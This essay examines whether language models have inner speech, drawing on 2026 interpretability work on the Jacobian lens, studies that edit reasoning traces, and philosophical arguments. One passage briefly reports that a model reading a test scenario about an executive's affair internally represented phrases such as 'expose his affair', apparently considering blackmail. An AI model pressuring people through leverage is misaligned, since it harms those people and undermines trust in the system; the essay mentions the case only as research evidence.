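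Some steps may be dispensable because the trace repeats itself. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) suggests that a model can recover an answer from other steps after researchers alter an important one. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested replacing steps already marked as unnecessary with text from a different problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But replacing a random step lowered accuracy by only about two points, so an unchanged answer after a single alteration is weak evidence about the trace as a whole. On a set of logic problems whose steps depend closely on one another, however, replacing even the supposedly unnecessary steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

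A model can also repair the damage. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the traces of nine open models and let them continue writing. They inserted random characters, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, among other things. The models usually still reached the right answer, but some kinds of damage made their traces more than 200% longer. A tester who looked only at the final answers would miss this extra writing and might think that the damaged steps had no effect. Rewording a trace while keeping its content lowered accuracy, possibly because it removed expressions of doubt such as "wait".

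The clearest test changes a trace so that it leads to a specific wrong answer. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) did this with a model that makes navigation decisions. Replacing the trace while keeping the image and instructions the same ruined the model's decisions, even when the new trace was plausible and only reversed the direction, for example by changing "left" to "right". In that task, the model was following the conclusion of its trace.

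The number table from the previous section allows a similar test. Starting from 3, the correct path is 6, 1, 8, 2, 4. The tester replaces the trace with "3, 8, 2, 4, 7", which takes one wrong step, from 3 to 8, and then follows the table correctly. The model must give the final number at once. If it relies on the trace, it will go from 7 to 5 and answer "5". If it ignores the trace and works out the puzzle itself, it will answer "4". With many tables, the tester can count how often the model does each.

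This requires a model whose trace the tester can edit. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because the public can't see their traces. Results like these therefore mostly come from open models and may not hold for the leading commercial ones.

### Keeping track of hidden text

Hidden traces also complicate the earlier probes. If a chatbot correctly judges a rhyme or follows the number table, it may have written several paragraphs of working that the user never saw. Someone who mistakes this for an immediate answer will give the activations credit for work that the model did in writing. A tester should therefore record:

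- the exact model version and the date, because a product can keep its name while the model behind it changes;
- the reasoning setting, and whether it turns reasoning off or only reduces it;
- any tools the model could use, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and whether it used them;
- any instructions that the developer adds to the prompt, if the tester can find them out, since Buckner notes that companies usually hide these from users;
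- whether the model produced hidden text, and how many tokens of it.

The charge for a reply may reveal text that the developer doesn't show. *Beyond Semantics* points out that companies charge for output tokens, and that reasoning traces account for many of these. If a chatbot replies with one word and the bill lists 400 output tokens, the chatbot almost certainly wrote something else first. A small count is good evidence that it didn't, unless the system passes activations rather than words between its steps.

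## Looking inside the model while it answers

When a model answers immediately, the conversation reveals little about what happened in its activations. Researchers with access to the network can read those activations and can change them to see whether the answer changes.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that the model represented Texas as an unspoken step before answering "Austin". That kind of tracing covers one question at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that works on any text. The researchers used it on newer Claude models and found a small, changing set of words that the models use in their reasoning without writing them.

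### How the Jacobian lens works

A language model uses a list of several thousand numbers at its top layer to score the possible next tokens. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the same scoring to a list from a lower layer, skipping the layers in between. This works fairly well near the top but often produces gibberish lower down, because the layers change how the numbers encode information.

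The Jacobian lens first converts the lower list into the form used at the top. To find the conversion, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change to each number at one layer would change each number at the top, for the same token and for later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*z*(*t*′) / ∂*h*ₗ(*t*)

Here *h*ₗ(*t*) is the list at layer *l* for the token in position *t*, and *z*(*t*′) is the list at the top for the token in position *t*′, which is either *t* or later. The fraction is a Jacobian matrix, a table that shows how much each number in *z* changes per unit of change in each number in *h*. The average covers all the texts and all such pairs of positions.

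The lens then turns any activation from that layer into a ranking of the whole vocabulary:

lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

Here, norm rescales the converted list, *W* is the model's own table for scoring tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it does in the formula for choosing the next token.

Suppose the lists had only two numbers. Raising the first number at the lower layer by 0.01 raises the first number at the top by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.01. Raising the second number by 0.01 raises only the second at the top, also by 0.01. The rates are then (2, −1) and (0, 1), so an activation of (3, 1) becomes

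3 × (2, −1) + 1 × (0, 1) = (6, −2)

If the model scores "spider" by the first number and "ant" by the second, the lens ranks "spider" first.

Averaging over many texts separates what an activation means from how the model uses it in a particular text. In a question about legs, activity for "spider" may make "eight" more likely. Across many unrelated texts, the same activity mostly makes "spider" itself more likely, so averaging preserves the link to "spider" but not the one to "eight".

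The lens gives every token a direction, a pattern of numbers that makes the model more likely to say that token when added to its activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that can be made by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers and little but the next token in the last few. In between, it often lists words that are in neither the prompt nor the reply. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 read some fabricated search results, the list included "fake" and "injection", although the model's reply didn't mention the results.

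### Swapping a spider for an ant

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, but the model might represent the word without using it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore exchanged "spider" for "ant" in the activations:

*h*′ = *h* + (*a* − *b*)(*v* − *u*)

Here *u* and *v* are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and *a* and *b* are the amounts of each in the activation *h*. If the activation contained 5 of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap changes these to 1 and 5 and leaves everything else the same. After the swap, the model answered "6".

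They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap made the matching answer the model's first choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "ant" might already contain a little of "6", in which case the swap would supply the answer rather than the animal. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers directly at various depths. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model was apparently using the animal before it had worked out the number of legs.

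They also tested whether the lens had found the part of the activations that matters. They built a separate representation of each intermediate concept by averaging the activations from other prompts that implied it, then split this into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but across 90 questions, swapping it produced the expected answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers held the concept's lens directions fixed, swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time, so its earlier effect had come mostly through those directions.

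For questions like the one about the spider, this is good evidence for the second of the four claims set out at the start, that the model represents an intermediate result and its answer depends on it. The lens can also show the order of several results. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers.

But numbers are harder to change than to read. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one swap would work for many questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to match. Of 192 such swaps, 76 succeeded, and 101 did when the researchers doubled their strength. At normal strength, the swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. Either the model calculates with small numbers somewhere else, or its own representation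 of them doesn't match the directions for the number words. The result for 21 and 42 still holds, because the researchers confirmed by another method that the calculation depended on those layers. But the failures mean that a number on the list may not be the state the model calculates with.

### Thinking of fruit while copying a sentence

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to write "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens listed "orange" and sometimes "lemon", along with words about the activity, such as "thinking" and "imagery". When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens listed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The sentence the model wrote mentioned neither the fruit nor the arithmetic.

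This resembles the test in which a model solves one problem while writing about something else. But 3² − 2 is easy enough for the model to answer immediately, and the researchers read the answer from the activations instead of checking whether the extra writing helped the model reach it.

It is less clear that the model was concentrating on purpose. The subject almost never appeared on the list when the prompt didn't mention it, but merely mentioning it put it there in most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it raised the rate only modestly. The better evidence of control is that the subject appeared much less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant to the task than when the prompt simply mentioned it. Telling the model not to think about the subject hardly reduced how often it appeared, much as people told not to think of a white bear find themselves thinking of one.

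Two tasks done at once could interfere with each other. When the model was asked to keep both citrus fruits and farm animals in mind, both were often on the list at the same token, at about the rate expected by chance. When it was given a concept and an arithmetic problem, the two seldom appeared together. At tokens where one was on the list, the other was also there 9% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance. The arithmetic answer also got near the top of the list in fewer trials, down from 95% to 72%.

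When Sonnet 4.5 was told not to think about something while copying the sentence, "damn" appeared near the top of the list in 82% of trials and a word such as "failed" in 93%. Neither appeared when it was told to think about the thing. In the version of the model before assistant training, the figures were 30% and 17%. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model was noticing its failure to suppress the thought. But the unwanted thought appeared in nearly every trial, so there were almost no successful trials for comparison, and the instruction alone may bring up such words.

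### Naming the unspoken words

The fourth claim requires a model to report its silent words as well as use them. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens listed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" inside the model, it answered "Rugby".

The report therefore depends on the activations, but this doesn't show that the model picked a sport when it was told to think of one. A chatbot that picks a sport only at the last moment would also have "Soccer" in its activations just before saying it.

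A second experiment separated the thought from the report by having the researchers supply the thought. They told the model that they might have put a thought into its activations, and added the direction for a concept, such as "lightning", while it processed the user's message. In most trials with 100 such concepts, the model named the right one. It didn't say the word earlier in its reply, so the direction wasn't just making it say the word as soon as it could. However, the researchers had apparently started the model's reply for it with a claim that it had detected a thought. If so, the experiment tests only whether the model can name a thought, and leaves open whether it can notice one.

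The lens picks out directions by their effect on what a model says, so some link between those directions and the model's reports is built in. Gurnee and colleagues therefore split concepts into two parts again in the experiment with the sport and similar categories, separating the part made of lens directions from the rest. Swapping the lens part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%, even though the rest made up about 93% of the variation. So the model could hardly use most of what it represented about a concept when it had to name it.

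A model might also correctly report that it had an intermediate result, such as 42, in its activations, yet invent the method it used to get there. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point to earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them.

### Taking the words away

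If a model uses silent words for some of its reasoning, removing them should affect some tasks and not others. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to say next, since removing those could spoil an answer without affecting the reasoning behind it.

With the widest band, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It still did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a review was positive or a sentence was grammatical. It did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries and analogies. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because it could write out the steps it could no longer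 do silently.

A more precise experiment used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. One was in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was on the list about equally often in all of these tasks, so finding a word there doesn't show that the answer depends on it.

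The model can even use information when the word for it is missing from the list. In text with lines of a fixed width, the model broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared on the list. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, number words appeared, and replacing the forties with the sixties changed the model's answer from "46" to "65". The same swap did not change where the model broke the lines.

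This is direct evidence against the claim that a model always needs silent words. A model has to identify the language in some way to continue a Spanish passage, but it doesn't need the silent word "Spanish", even if it has that word and uses it for other things.

A model can rely more on its internal representation of a word when avoiding the word than when saying it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing an unrelated country instead had a much smaller effect.

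Descriptions of experience depended on these words too. When the researchers removed them while a model described its stream of consciousness, its language stayed fluent but became flat and mechanical. The same happened when it described a person opening an unexpected letter. The words therefore seem to help the model write about experience in general, so their effect isn't evidence that its descriptions of its own experience are true.

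### Other researchers and open models

According to global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness, the brain has many specialised processes that run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role in a language model, but they take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

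Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the study "a landmark in consciousness research" and think Claude clearly has many of the ingredients of consciousness as they define it. They also list large differences from people. Claude has no body, no lasting memory of events, and no activity that continues when nobody is using it. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged drafts and ideas with the Anthropic team, which ran new experiments in response, including the one about avoiding "France".

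The comparison doesn't settle whether Claude has inner speech, because a workspace doesn't have to contain words. A person's workspace can also contain an image or a planned movement.

*J-Space* (2026), an article by an outside author on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is more cautious. It accepts that the models make a small part of their information widely available, but finds the evidence too weak to conclude that training rediscovered the brain's workspace. It also notes that the lens can miss anything a model represents in a form it isn't disposed to put into words.

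The same article reports a test of the lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, and words such as "legs" and "claws" followed at layer 25. This shows that the lens can find a plausible intermediate word in a model other than Claude. It doesn't replicate the main result, because the test used only one prompt and didn't involve swapping the word to see whether the answer changed.

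Outsiders can now run that experiment. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, links to the code and to a demonstration on open models. The website Neuronpedia has prepared lenses for dozens of these models. Until others publish swap experiments on them, the evidence that models use these words comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

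### A list of words or a sentence

In the same summary, Anthropic likens the J-space to the way some people "think in words". The J-space meets much of Mann and Gregory's definition of inner speech. Its representations are internal in the strict sense, unlike a reasoning trace. The model generates them, since "spider" was not in the user's message, though whether a model counts as an agent is as uncertain here as it was for traces. They are accessible in both senses of the term, because later layers use them and the model can often name them. The definition also requires linguistic structure, and there are two separate doubts about whether the representations have it.

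The first question is whether the representations are words at all. The lens can only output tokens, so it would label anything it found with a word, even a concept with no words attached. Some results suggest that it finds concepts. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", its list included the English word "big", and swapping this for "long" changed its Chinese answer to the word for "long". After the model read the single word "shark", the list included "whale", "fish" and "ocean", which look more like aspects of one idea than like inner speech. A related problem is that the lens shows only pieces of concepts longer than one token, so "blackmail" appears as "black".

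The line-length experiment doesn't settle whether the model thinks in words before it answers. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the first letter of the number, the model answered "F", and after the swap it answered "S". Finding the "F" requires the word "forty", not just the quantity, but the model could have held the quantity and spelled it only at the end.

Still, these representations are connected to words in something like the way Vygotsky thought inner speech remains connected to them even when condensed. The Jacobian lens identifies activations by how much they dispose the model to say a particular word, so it wouldn't detect a quantity with no such effect.

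The second doubt is that a list of words leaves out grammar. A list containing "dog", "cat" and "chased" is the same whether the dog chased the cat or the cat chased the dog. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the J-space as a loose collection of concepts. They think it plausible that the model also organises these concepts, for example by giving them roles, in a way the lens can't detect.

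Researchers also trained a second model to try to describe activations in short phrases instead of single words. When Haiku 4.5 read about an executive's affair in a test scenario, this method produced phrases such as "expose his affair and". The phrases are easier to interpret than a list of single words, but their grammar may come from the second model. The method also gives each phrase a single direction and adds the directions together, so it doesn't show that the parts of a phrase combine inside the model being studied.

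Dehaene and Naccache see a hint of symbolic structure in the middle layers, where a few words usually stand out sharply from the rest of the vocabulary, as one would expect if the network were imitating separate symbols. In people, they argue, the workspace acquired symbols that combine by rules, which made language and mathematics possible. But symbols can be separate without combining by rules, as in a shopping list, and nobody has yet shown that the words in the J-space combine that way.

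On the present evidence, the J-space doesn't meet Mann and Gregory's definition. One could relax the definition because condensed inner speech also loses most of its grammar, but condensed speech still expresses a thought. Someone at the tram stop who thinks "B" is thinking something about a particular tram, and can expand the word into a sentence. A list that merely contains "B" and "tram" doesn't express a thought about any tram.

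A tester could look for the missing structure by giving an open model many short stories in which one animal chases another. Each story would end with a question that requires the model to work out which animal is the chaser without naming it, such as how many legs the chaser has. If a dog chases a duck, the answer is four, and if the duck chases the dog, it is two. The tester would then look for a change to the activations that reverses the roles while leaving "dog", "duck" and "chased" as strong as before. If the same change also reversed the answers in stories about other animals, the model would be using something closer to a sentence than a list of words.

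## How to choose a question and rule out other explanations

Few testers can read a model's activations, and even those who can must choose what to ask it. The table compares the questions Mann and Gregory asked their chatbot with the later tests. The last column gives the strongest claim that a success supports once the control rules out the main shortcut. The claims are that the system (1) computes something before it answers, (2) represents an intermediate result, (3) has that result in words, and (4) can use and report those words.

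| Question or check | What it seems to require | Support for this | Main shortcut | Control | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you have inner speech?" | Looking inward | People seem to do it | Repeating what people say about themselves | Change the activations and see if the report follows | 2, with a report |
| Last word of an unwritten answer | Composing the answer silently | What a person would presumably do | Naming a word that suits the topic | Compare with full answers and another model's guesses | 2, for one word |
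| "Do these words rhyme?" | Sounding out both words | Experiments on people, which only partly support it | Comparing spellings | Pairs whose spelling misleads | 2, for sounds |
| Keeping a secret word | Holding the word between turns | Presumption, and a theorem with a gap | Making up consistent answers | Split the conversation into branches | 2, if the system has no notes |
| Choosing a language by solving a problem | Solving it before writing | The reply has no room for working | Always switching or never switching | A reversed version of the test | 1, or 2 if the problem has a hidden step |
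| Following a number table | Taking steps in order | A proof, for long problems | Combining steps, or writing a hidden trace | New tables and a check for hidden text | 2 |
| Replacing a reasoning trace | Using the written words | The experiment itself | Working out the answer without the trace | A trace that leads to a different answer | Use of words, but written ones |
| Swapping a word in the activations | Using an unspoken word | The experiment itself | Using an idea that the tool merely labels with a word | Swap two words for the same thing | 2, with a report; 3 if the control works |

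Nobody has yet established the third claim for words that a model doesn't write. The last control in the table could test it, but only on an open model.

### What can support a necessity claim

Introspection, which Mann and Gregory rely on for the last-word questions, gives the weakest support. It is unreliable evidence even for people. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente (2010), in *'What the…!' The role of inner speech in conscious thought*, mention one study that found inner speech at least a quarter of the time and another that found it 75% of the time. Even an accurate report would not show that people have to think the way they report thinking.

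Experiments on people are better, but mainly for refuting a claim that a task requires something. If people can judge rhymes while their inner voice is busy, then judging rhymes doesn't require an inner voice. If everyone had failed, we would have learned much less about machines, because the cause could have been a limit of human memory.

A philosophical argument can apply to machines if it rests on what the task requires rather than on how human minds work. Munroe's argument about mental arithmetic doesn't meet this condition, because it depends on the limits of human working memory. Even an argument that meets it can have a doubtful premise, in which case a good experiment may be more useful.

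The best support is a proof about the system itself. Merrill and Sabharwal gave one for transformers, but it concerns only the number of steps, not whether the steps are in words.

### Whether thinking about thoughts requires words

The most ambitious philosophical argument comes from José Luis Bermúdez, who holds that people need language to think consciously about their own or others' thoughts. His main examples are checking whether one belief supports another and working out what someone else believes. If he is right about every thinker, a chatbot that does either of these must use words. Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*, set out his argument in nine steps, which come down to these:

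1. To think consciously about a thought, a person must represent it in a form they are conscious of.
2. That form must be like either language or an image.
3. It must also show how the thought is built from its parts.
4. A sentence shows this, but an image doesn't.
5. The sentence can't be in a "language of thought", an inner code that some philosophers believe people think in, because nobody is conscious of such a code.
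6. So it must be a sentence in a natural language, such as English.

A picture can show a church to the left of a Chinese restaurant, but the sentence "The church is to the left of the Chinese restaurant" also separates the church, the restaurant and the relation between them. Someone who can have this thought can also use each part in other thoughts. For example, they can use the same relation to think that the bank is to the left of the school.

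Bernués and Jorba object that people can do both of Bermúdez's tasks without inner speech. In a 1981 experiment by Evans and Brooks, people judged whether conclusions followed logically while counting aloud. They did no worse than a control group and answered faster. Forgeot d'Arc and Ramus had adults watch silent cartoons and choose the most plausible ending while repeating words from headphones. The repetition lowered their performance but didn't affect their ability to attribute beliefs to the characters. In another study, children aged two and a half to four and a half showed how sure they were of a memory by pointing to a picture of a confident or a doubtful character. Inner speech is thought to develop at six or seven, though the children could have talked aloud.

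Bernués and Jorba call the evidence about reasoning conclusive. That is too strong, because people may be able to say some words silently between the ones they say aloud. The evidence about beliefs is also mixed. Bernués and Jorba mention only in passing a 2007 study by Newton and de Villiers with the subtitle "Adults fail nonverbal false-belief reasoning".

Their other objection is based on the fact that inner speech is often fragmentary. Someone who thinks "supermarket!" may mean that they need to get there before it closes. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente had already argued that such a fragment needs interpreting just as much as a picture does. They draw a comparison with a chairperson, who can tell a speaker that time is up either by saying "no time" or by pointing at a watch.

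Bermúdez replied that unconscious processes settle what inner speech means. Bernués and Jorba think this leaves him with a dilemma. If unconscious processes supply the meaning, "supermarket!" should work as well as the full sentence. If the extra words help by showing the thought's structure, a logician's formula should work even better, but hardly anyone talks to themselves in formulas.

In a second reply, *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, Bermúdez (2026) says that settling what a sentence means is different from making it available for further thought. He never claimed that inner speech settles meaning. He also thinks ordinary sentences show enough structure, since medieval logicians could explain in Latin the difference between every farmer beating the same donkey and each farmer beating some donkey, and a logician who wants a formula has to start from a sentence.

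This is a reasonable answer to the dilemma, but Bermúdez's answer to the experiments needs more support. He suggests that they may show more primitive abilities that resemble thinking about thoughts but don't require language. For example, a person might track what someone else can see without representing what that other person believes. To make this convincing, he needs a way to distinguish the primitive ability from the full one without simply assuming that only the full one involves language.

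The same reply makes it hard to base a probe on his argument. A chatbot that spots a flaw in an argument might be using one of the primitive abilities. His claim also covers only conscious thinking, so we would first have to know whether the chatbot is conscious. And he accepts that written sentences can serve the purpose, so a reasoning trace would be enough.

### How much a correct answer is worth

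A correct answer is strong evidence for one explanation only if the other explanations make it unlikely. Suppose one model judges rhymes by silently sounding out the words and gets 90% of ordinary pairs right, while another compares spellings and gets 80% right. If we don't know which model we are talking to, a correct answer favours the first by 90 to 80, or 1.125 to 1. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio, and we multiply the odds by it:

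odds after = odds before × P(answer | sounds out) / P(answer | compares spellings)

If a model is equally likely to sound out words or go by spelling, a correct answer on an ordinary pair raises the probability that it sounds out words from 50% to only 53%. On pairs where the spelling misleads, a model that sounds out words still gets 90% right, but one that goes by spelling gets only 10%. The first is nine times as likely to answer correctly, so one correct answer raises the probability from 50% to 90%. It would take 19 correct answers on ordinary pairs to provide as much evidence.

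Wrong answers are also evidence. On an ordinary pair, the first model is wrong 10% of the time and the second, the speller, is wrong 20% of the time, so a mistake favours the speller by 2 to 1. One mistake offsets the evidence from about six correct answers.

The ratio of 9 to 1 favours silent sounding-out only over spelling. Suppose the model could instead have memorised rhyming dictionaries, and that this would also get 90% of the misleading pairs right. If we start by giving sounding-out a probability of 10%, and spelling and memory 45% each, a correct answer on a misleading pair raises sounding-out to about 17% and memory to 75%, and lowers spelling to about 8%. More correct answers would eventually rule out spelling, but they could never raise sounding-out above about 18%, because sounding-out and memory make a correct answer equally likely and memory started out four and a half times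 as probable.

A tester who hadn't considered memory as an explanation would have taken the same answers as proof that the model sounds out words. Testers should therefore list as many other explanations as they can, ask other people to add to the list, and leave some probability for explanations nobody has thought of.

Ten correct answers on misleading pairs are much better evidence of sounding-out if the pairs use ten different irregular spellings. If each answer were independent evidence favouring sounding-out by 9 to 1, all ten would favour it by 9^10 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. But suppose every pair relies on the same exception, such as the "ea" in "steak" and "break", and a model that knows the exception gets all ten right. If a model that sounds out words has a 90% chance of knowing it and one that compares spellings has a 10% chance, all ten answers together favour sounding-out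 by only 9 to 1.

### Whether conversation can reveal a mind

Turing argued that we can judge a machine by conversation because people already judge each other this way. He didn't mean this as a definition of thinking. In a 1952 radio broadcast, quoted in McDermott (2013), *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, he said that whether a machine can pass is "not the same as 'Do machines think,'" but close enough for his purposes. McDermott adds that Turing thought passing would be enough to show intelligence, but not necessary for it.

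The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues that passing a conversation test isn't enough to show intelligence. He imagines programmers who write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's remarks are sensible. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far and types its next line. The machine could discuss anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand.

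Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

This machine would be too large to build. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 sentences, far more than there are particles in the universe. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against the claim that intelligence is simply the ability to respond sensibly.

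That is a good reply to a definition, but it does little to weaken conversation as evidence. The table is so large that a real chatbot is almost certainly not using one. A small table is a realistic alternative explanation, however, because a model that has memorised the answer to a famous question doesn't need to work it out. Block himself suggests that a limited set of stored conversations combined with some simple tricks might do as well as most people. Asking new questions helps rule this out.

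McDermott questions whether even the full table would be unintelligent. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind. Another program could turn it into a table of its replies, without programmers having to think of them. McDermott argues that if we attribute mental states to the original program, we should attribute them to the table too. This seems less plausible for inner speech, because the original program might have produced silent words while working out a reply, but the table only looks up the result.

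Mann and Gregory's objection applies to existing machines. A language model learns from a vast amount of text written by people, so it may reproduce the usual signs of a mind without having what causes those signs in people.

The best reply is that a model that learned from people may still work out an answer instead of repeating one, and that this difference is what matters. Block, discussing his own machine, similarly says that if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents helped to produce it.

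The imitation objection is therefore stronger against some questions than others. It leaves "Yes, I have inner speech" with almost no value as evidence, but it barely weakens a correct answer about a newly shuffled table of numbers, since no human text contains that answer. A model might imitate the way people solve such problems, but if it gets new ones right, it is still solving them. A supporter of Turing can also reply that imitation is one more rival explanation, and that a tester can look for questions where it predicts a different answer. Someone who argues this way can still use conversation as evidence, but has to accept that sounding human isn't enough.

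### A test for unspoken words

A tester who wants evidence of unspoken words, not just ideas, can ask about the names of things without giving the names. For example, the tester could ask, "Does the name of the large furry animal that hibernates rhyme with the name of a one-person seat with a back?" The answer is yes, because "bear" rhymes with "chair". The rhyme test by Nedergaard and Lupyan used pictures for a similar reason.

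The necessity claim is that a system can't reliably judge whether two things' names rhyme without representing something about the form of both names. Rhyme depends on the words, so "bear" and "chair" rhyme in English, but their German equivalents, "Bär" and "Stuhl", don't. This argument applies to machines as well as people, because it rests on what a rhyme is. But it doesn't show that the system uses anything like silent speech, since the system needs only the ends of the words and could look up their sounds.

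The tester arranges the words in sets of four, so that each word appears in one rhyming pair and one non-rhyming pair. The tester could add "ear", described as the part of the head that detects sound, and "deer", described as the forest animal whose males grow antlers. The table shows the answers that different strategies would produce, and the correct answers to a control question about legs.

| Names left out of the question | Rhyme, judged by sound | Rhyme, judged by spelling | Always "no" | Control: same number of legs? |
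|---|---|---|---|---|
| bear, chair | yes | no | no | yes |
| ear, deer | yes | no | no | no |
| bear, ear | no | yes | no | no |
| chair, deer | no | no | no | yes |

Judging the pairs by sound gives four correct answers, judging them by spelling gives one, and always answering "no" gives two. A model that says "yes" only to the bear and the ear is bad at judging rhymes, but it is apparently comparing the spellings of words that nobody has written. That would also be evidence of unspoken words, though as spellings rather than sounds.

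One alternative explanation is that the model has seen the question before, so the tester should write new descriptions. Another is that it writes the names in a hidden reasoning trace. The tester should turn reasoning off, allow only "yes" or "no", check the number of output tokens, and ask each question in a new conversation.

Three further controls show what a failure means. The tester asks the model to:

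- name each described thing, which shows whether it knows the intended word;
- judge the same rhymes with the names written out, which shows whether it can compare them;
- say whether the two described things have the same number of legs.

To answer the question about legs, the model has to identify two things from their descriptions, recall a property of each and compare them. The rhyme question takes the same steps, but the property is the sound of the name. If the model can answer the question about legs but not the one about rhymes, the number of steps is probably not the problem, though recalling sounds might take more layers than recalling legs. For sets without animals or furniture, the tester could ask about another property, such as whether both things are alive.

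A full test might use 40 sets, with as many different vowels and spellings as possible. Before looking at the answers to the rhyme questions, the tester should replace any set in which the model gives a different name, such as "stag" for "deer". The tester should also ask a few dozen people whether the pairs rhyme and replace any set on which they disagree. The example would fail in New Zealand, where many people pronounce "bear" and "beer" alike.

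The four rhyme questions in a set use the same four words, so the answers aren't independent, and each set should count as one result. A model passes a set if it gets all four questions right. A model that guesses has a one in 16 chance of passing each set. Out of 40 sets, it would pass two or three on average, and the chance of it passing at least eight is below 1%. A model that always says "no", or that goes by spelling, would pass no sets built like the example. A model that got each question right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass about 26 sets (40 × 0.9⁴).

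Suppose a model names nearly everything correctly, passes 34 sets when the names are written out, and gets all four questions about legs right in 34 sets. But it passes only three sets when it has to judge rhymes from descriptions, and its errors don't follow spelling. This would count against inner speech, because the model knows the words, can compare their sounds and can combine two descriptions, but doesn't seem to use the sounds of words it hasn't written. If it also failed the questions with written names or the questions about legs, we would learn little about inner speech.

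The tester should decide before the test how strongly each result would count. For example, a model with inner speech might have a 10% chance of this kind of failure, perhaps because its inner speech is condensed and has lost its sounds, while a model without it might have an 80% chance. The failure would then count against inner speech by 8 to 1. If the only other result is a pass, the chances of passing are 90% and 20%, so a pass would favour inner speech by 4.5 to 1. A pass counts for less here because a model without inner speech might still look up the sounds.

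With an open model, the tester can go further by swapping a word for its synonym inside the model. "Sofa" and "couch" name the same piece of furniture, but only "couch" rhymes with "pouch". The tester asks whether the name for a long padded seat rhymes with the name for the pocket where a kangaroo carries its young. If "sofa" is active inside the model, the model should answer "no". The tester then replaces "sofa" with "couch" in the activations. If the answer changes to "yes" while answers about how many people the seat holds stay the same, the model must have been using the word and not just the idea of the furniture.
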